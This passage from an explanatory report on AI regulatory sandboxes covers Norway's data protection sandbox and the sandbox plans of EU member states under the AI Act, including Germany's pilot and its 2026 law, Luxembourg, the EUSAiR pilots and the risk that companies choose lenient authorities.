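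Even so, Datatilsynet gave the police college guidance rather than simply telling it to stop. At the launch of the exit report, officials said the question of training on real cases had taken 10 to 12 pages to answer, and that the answer was closer to "do it this way" than to yes or no. In a similar project on software that tracks pupils' learning, Datatilsynet advised the developers to seek a legal basis through a pending amendment to the Education Act.

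### Adviser and enforcer

Datatilsynet had a reputation as a strict regulator. In 2020 it banned Norway's COVID-19 contact tracing app. Paul and Åm studied how its staff combined this role with helping developers, using project documents, seminar transcripts and interviews with three officials. They found that the sandbox had led officials to look for solutions together with "partners", where previously they had kept more distance.

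Paul and Åm saw a conflict of roles in the NAV project. An official said that when the law stood in the way of innovation, the authority would go to the ministry to get it changed. But the law in question was the data protection law that Datatilsynet enforces. Asking lawmakers for a clear legal basis is legitimate and better than letting an agency proceed without one, but the regulator then speaks for a project whose risks it is supposed to judge independently. Paul and Åm also worry that the need for trust could lead officials to tone down their concerns in public.

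The officials answered that a sandbox project "is not a compliance check". The exit reports are guidance, participants remain responsible for obeying the law, and Datatilsynet can still take action against them. The officials also expected that learning about real AI systems would make them better inspectors, but they gave no example. They said that nothing "horrific" had come up in the sandbox, partly because most projects were at an early stage.

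They were more critical of the staff time the sandbox took. In 2023 Datatilsynet had 68 staff for more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. One official said the sandbox sometimes replaced enforcement the authority should have carried out. The extra state funding solves only part of this problem, because experienced lawyers and technologists cannot work on the sandbox and enforcement at the same time.

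Officials also regretted the lack of follow-up. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project," one said. They thought a later inspection of a participant was unlikely because resources were short. By the time of the study, the NAV case had apparently led to no change in the law, which surprised the officials, given NAV's size and political influence.

The study shows how three people inside the authority saw their work. It does not include interviews with participants or people whose data the projects used, and it does not measure whether enforcement fell after the sandbox opened. But the officials had little reason to exaggerate their own programme's drawbacks, so their complaints about lost enforcement and missing follow-up are more credible than their hopes for better inspections.

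### Two choices that differ from Spain's

Datatilsynet offers free guidance "in exchange for full openness" about its assessments, a condition applicants must accept before they enter. It publishes project plans and detailed exit reports, so anyone can read why it doubted the legality of PrevBOT. Spain's decree kept participants' information confidential, so the Spanish ministry has not said which of its twelve systems failed to finish.

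Foreign regulators often asked the Norwegian officials why a business would join a sandbox that offered no exemptions and published its findings, but Datatilsynet has not had trouble finding good projects. One reason may be that a large share of its participants are public bodies, which have fewer trade secrets to protect than Spain's mostly commercial participants. An official also assumed that Norwegians' trust in the public sector would make it easier to talk openly about controversial systems.

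The second difference is how developed the projects are. Spain wanted systems that would be ready for the market by the end of its pilot. Datatilsynet accepts projects at different stages but prefers those still being designed. Some were further along. For example, a hospital trust in Bergen brought a finished tool for predicting which patients would soon be readmitted.

Early advice suits data protection law because developers who lack a legal basis can find out before paying to build the system and before violating anyone's rights. But officials learn less about how a system performs in use. Officials told Paul and Åm that they could give more specific advice on mature projects because the developers already knew how data would flow through the system. Spain's choice made more sense for the AI Act's technical requirements, such as accuracy and event logging, which are hard to check on a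 product that hasn't been built.

### Norway's sandbox and the AI Act

Norway is outside the EU but applies much of its market law through the European Economic Area. It is adopting the AI Act and has named Nkom, its communications authority, as supervisor. When Paul and Åm wrote their study, Norway had not yet adapted its existing sandbox to the Act or moved it to another authority. It is unconfirmed who will run the AI Act sandbox.

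Whoever runs Norway's AI Act sandbox will still need to involve Datatilsynet, the data protection authority, in projects that use personal data. Under Article 57 of the Act, Datatilsynet could not fine a participant that it had supervised and that had followed its advice in good faith, although it can still fine participants in its own sandbox.

That sandbox has meanwhile moved further from AI. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* lists four reports from February 2026 from a joint sandbox with the financial regulator, mainly about how banks and other companies can share information to fight fraud and money laundering. These questions will remain after the AI Act takes effect, so Norway would have reason to keep a data protection sandbox alongside a new one for AI.

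## Sandboxes in other EU member states

In mid-2025 Spain was the only EU country with an AI Act sandbox in operation. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, used public information from June of that year to sort the member states into four groups:

- **Running a sandbox:** Spain
- **Building one:** Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland
- **Intending to build one:** Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Netherlands
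- **No detailed public plans:** Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Estonia, Portugal, Malta, Cyprus, Bulgaria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia

These figures add up to 26 of the EU's 27 countries and leave out Greece. Marcelin repeated them for the European Parliament in April 2026 without correction.

Other lists include more sandboxes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (May 2025) describes Denmark's sandbox as operational, while Ahern puts Denmark among the countries without detailed plans. The two were probably counting different kinds of sandbox. Ahern notes separately that the data protection authorities of Denmark, France and Luxembourg have experience with sandboxes where AI raises questions under the GDPR. Such a sandbox can deal entirely with AI and still not meet the duty in Article 57, which only a market surveillance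 or notifying authority can fulfil. The German term for a regulatory sandbox, *Reallabor*, adds to the confusion because it also covers innovation labs with no regulatory role.

At least two of Ahern's entries were out of date by December 2026, because Spain's pilot had closed and Germany had passed a law requiring a sandbox. No member state is confirmed to have an AI Act sandbox running, although some of the five that were building one in 2025 may have opened theirs since. The deadline for opening one is August 2027.

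Ahern suggests that experience with financial technology sandboxes helped some countries plan AI sandboxes faster, but the evidence is thin. Ahern lists financial sandboxes in eight of the ten countries that had or planned an AI sandbox, but also in ten of the sixteen that did not.

### Germany's simulation

Germany simulated an AI Act sandbox before German law had put anyone in charge of AI sandboxes. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, began the seven-month simulation in May 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse.

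Two start-ups developing medical devices agreed to take part, and the sandbox phase lasted about five months. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), the final report by the three authorities, both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data that it could lawfully use. The authorities therefore did no technical testing and instead examined how the AI Act, the EU's medical device rules and the GDPR overlap. They gave each company an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

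The Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) presents the roadmap as a main result. The roadmap shows how a developer can meet the AI Act and the medical device rules together. According to the press release, sandbox documents "may significantly speed up" conformity assessment, but the pilot could not test this because its products were too far from the market.

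The final report is more useful on whom to admit. It recommends choosing companies with a legal question that:

- matters to other companies too
- holds back innovation in a substantial way
- a lawyer could not simply answer

A general need for advice is not enough for admission to a sandbox. The product should be advanced enough to test but still open to changes, and officials should check that suitable test data exist before admitting it. The authorities also suggest varying the help by stage, from an early feasibility study to a final technical check. They favour a mix of participants and note that regulators may also need projects from larger, experienced companies to learn enough.

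Companies often expected more support than the authorities could give. Officials may explain what the rules require, but they do not give legal advice, and the report advises telling companies this at the start. Support ends with the exit report.

The three authorities evaluated their own project, and two cases from one industry provide little evidence about hiring software or credit scoring. Still, the report openly describes the lack of usable data, a practical failure that other governments can plan for.

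### The German law of July 2026

In Germany, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), dated 22 July, requires the Bundesnetzagentur to set up and run at least one sandbox under Articles 57 and 58 of the EU AI Act. Other competent authorities may open their own. The digital ministry can set the details by ordinance or leave them to the Bundesnetzagentur.

The law does not limit the sandbox to certain industries or risk levels. The AI Act gives priority to SMEs, and the law also gives priority to research institutes, universities and their spin-offs with a seat or branch in the EU. They must meet the common selection criteria, and their participation must help bring a system from applied research to market.

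The Bundesnetzagentur will often advise on products that another authority supervises. The financial regulator oversees most AI used in regulated finance, and existing product authorities remain responsible for goods such as medical devices. The Bundesnetzagentur must cooperate with them and involve the data protection authority, which assesses whether a project meets the conditions of Article 59 for reusing personal data. All these authorities keep their powers, so a company can be confident of the advice it receives only if they are involved in its project.

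Participants get guidance and the AI Act's protection from fines. That protection adds little for public bodies, because German law already exempts them from those fines.

A draft law before the Bundestag, the German parliament, would let authorities grant temporary exemptions from some federal administrative rules, such as those on procedure and form, so that organisations can test innovations of any kind. *Abstimmung über Erprobung von Innovationen in Reallaboren* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote for 25 June 2026, but the outcome is unconfirmed. Such a law could not suspend the AI Act, because a national parliament cannot waive an EU regulation.

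The Bundesnetzagentur took up its new role at the end of July. It is unconfirmed whether it has opened the sandbox or admitted anyone.

### Luxembourg and Denmark: sandboxes for data protection

Luxembourg has a working sandbox, but it is based on data protection law. The National Commission for Data Protection (CNPD) runs it and calls it Sandkëscht, Luxembourgish for "sandbox". According to the OECD's *Sandkëscht* (2026), any organisation established in Luxembourg can apply, whatever its size or sector, with a project that uses new technology, especially AI. Projects generally last 9 to 18 months, compared with 3 to 6 months for most Norwegian projects.

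The CNPD's *Submit a project* limits the sandbox to legal questions within the authority's competence. Applicants must estimate how the project would affect people, unless they are taking part to find this out. The CNPD then scores the application, partly on how well it fits the authority's mission and strategy.

In the sandbox, the participant and the CNPD set objectives and success criteria, compare possible approaches, implement the chosen measures and monitor progress. The CNPD does not provide computing infrastructure, and participants remain fully responsible for their systems. Information exchanged in the sandbox is confidential, as it was in Spain's pilot.

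Luxembourg also plans a sandbox under the AI Act. Ahern quotes a description in which the sandbox provides "an assurance of compliance" and notified bodies "provide the stamp". Companies would value such an assurance, but it could lead them to expect too much, since a notified body must judge independently. Luxembourg had promised legislation by 2025, and it is unconfirmed whether the AI Act sandbox has opened.

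Denmark's sandbox also deals with AI under the GDPR, and the Future of Life Institute counted it as operational in May 2025. Its current entry rules are unconfirmed, as is the choice of authority for a Danish sandbox under the AI Act. Either country could adapt its existing sandbox instead of building a new one. Ahern suggests the same for Malta, where the digital innovation authority has run a sandbox for checking technology since 2022.

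### The Netherlands and other states

The Netherlands had plans for an AI Act sandbox by mid-2025, but it is unconfirmed whether one has opened or how the Dutch supervisors would share the work. France's data protection authority has sandbox experience, but no French sandbox under the AI Act has been confirmed.

Several other countries had already chosen who would be in charge, according to Ahern:

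| Country | Body expected to run or set up the sandbox | Position in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Traficom, the transport and communications agency | Draft law, expected in force by February 2026 |
| Lithuania | Innovation Agency and communications regulator | Rules amended to speed up the start |
| Latvia | National AI Centre | Enabling law passed |
| Czechia | Czech Standards Agency | Plans developed |
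| Hungary | A new AI office | Intention declared |

Poland and Croatia were still drafting their laws.

The choice of authority affects the advice a company receives. A communications regulator has experience supervising technology companies, but it may know little about discrimination in hiring or the safety of medical software. A sandbox authority might also interpret a requirement differently from the harmonised standard published later. Ahern thinks this is less likely where a standards body helps run the sandbox, as in the Czech Republic.

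### The EUSAiR pilots

The EU also funds EU Regulatory Sandboxes for AI (EUSAiR), a two-year project under the Digital Europe programme, with support from the AI Office. An Italian supercomputing research centre coordinates it with 13 partners. The project supplements national sandboxes by preparing guides, templates and models of cooperation for the authorities that will run them, and it tests this material on real cases.

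The pilots could take up to 90 use cases, from companies of any size and in any sector. Participants could get advice, test in a digital environment or test in real-world conditions. Sources differ on the dates. The Bundesnetzagentur's sandbox page lists October 2025 to June 2026, while the Commission's page for the pilots lists an April end date. Vouched, a company selected to take part, gives April to September 2026, so the organisers may have added a second round or extended the first.

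The number of companies that took part and the pilots' findings are unconfirmed. CybeRights' *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a later publication that EUSAiR supported, draws on a Brussels workshop and expert contributions, not on results from the pilots.

*The Sandbox Configurator* (2025) describes software designed to fit the EUSAiR project's plans for "à la carte" sandboxes. An authority would choose tests suited to a system from a shared library, and the software would create a test environment and a dashboard for following the results. Outside developers could add their own tests. This could spare small countries from having to build a laboratory for every type of AI, although they would still need staff who could interpret the results.

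The European Commission also wants European Digital Innovation Hubs, regional centres that help organisations adopt technology, to prepare applicants. The hubs could assess whether a system is ready for a sandbox and help define the legal question. This would deal with the problem in the German pilot, where the companies arrived without usable test data.

EUSAiR is a consortium, not a competent authority, so taking part does not by itself protect participants from fines or give them an exit report that certifiers must take into account.

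### Why companies might stay away

Sandboxes are voluntary, and Ahern doubts that they offer companies enough to make them join. Participants get no general relief from the law and leave without a presumption of compliance. They may also have to show algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with their competitors. Officials can stop a test that proves too risky, so a company unsure of its product might prefer to avoid the inspection.

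Companies can also get help outside the official sandboxes. The AI Office planned a service desk to answer small companies' questions in every EU language, and private firms sell testing in their own sandboxes, with no regulator present. The Future of Life Institute lists four EU-backed testing facilities, for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities, with more than €220 million in funding over five years.

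A company that only wants to test a high-risk system on real users may find a sandbox slow, because the sandbox authority can take three months just to decide on an application. Under the new German law, such a test outside a sandbox counts as approved if the authority has not answered within 30 days.

Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that large companies with good lawyers and testing teams may skip sandboxes for these reasons. Start-ups have fewer alternatives, because following technical standards also requires expertise and expensive testing.

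So far, demand has been stronger than this analysis would predict. Spain received 44 applications for 12 places, although its pilot offered neither exemptions nor protection from fines. But Spain had only a few places to fill, and companies had few official guides or standards to follow at the time. Ahern's concern becomes more serious once standards are available and 27 countries are looking for participants.

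### Lenient sandboxes and weak authorities

If companies do apply, they may look for the most lenient sandbox. The AI Act leaves much of the design to national governments, which also hope to attract AI businesses. Ahern warns that an authority could attract applicants by gaining a reputation for being easy on companies. She points to the GDPR, which national authorities have enforced unevenly even though its text is the same across the EU.

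Marcelin links this risk to money, because some authorities will have more resources than others and providers might deliberately choose the less stringent ones. A sandbox needs people who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and who can coordinate with several other regulators. In its bill, the German government estimated one-off costs of €3 million and running costs of €6.3 million, excluding staff, for IT systems, a sandbox and a link to the EU database. Spain's ministry had to run its pilot with its existing resources.

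No AI sandbox has yet produced evidence of this kind of shopping around, and companies could gain only a limited amount from it. Even a lenient authority cannot waive the AI Act's requirements, and a notified body can still reject the product. But a company that follows lenient advice in good faith is protected from fines, and its exit report helps in the conformity assessment.

Luxembourg's sandbox requires companies to have an establishment in the country, and Spain's pilot generally required a Spanish presence. If AI Act sandboxes keep such conditions, large groups with subsidiaries in several countries could pick the most convenient sandbox, while most start-ups would have to use the one in their home country. For start-ups, a shortage of experts at the home authority is the more immediate problem.

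Some competition could be useful. Ahern accepts that authorities might compete by being quick and well organised, for example by giving companies a single point of contact. This is hard to tell apart from leniency, since applicants may praise both as helpful.

The Commission's implementing regulation is supposed to prevent harmful competition through common rules on selection, procedure and exit reports, but its adoption is unconfirmed. Participation must have the same legal effects across the EU, so without common standards for how authorities run their sandboxes, a careless authority's exit report would have the same standing as a careful one's.

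The European AI Board, where all member states are represented, is meant to help authorities share what they learn. The Commission must also set up a single website with information on all the sandboxes. Ahern wants exit reports available there too, which would let authorities compare each other's advice. However, a participant can refuse to have its report published.

The recommendation on sandboxes that member states agreed in December 2026 is broader and weaker. It is not binding, so authorities can still be too lenient. The Brussels Times reports that it sets minimum elements for a shared European framework and recommends that governments keep paperwork low. Divissenko sees the proposal behind it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

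None of these measures pays for staff in a poorly funded authority. The AI Act allows countries to share the cost by running a sandbox together. In 2025 Ahern found no sign that any country planned to do this, and few successful precedents for cross-border sandboxes in finance.
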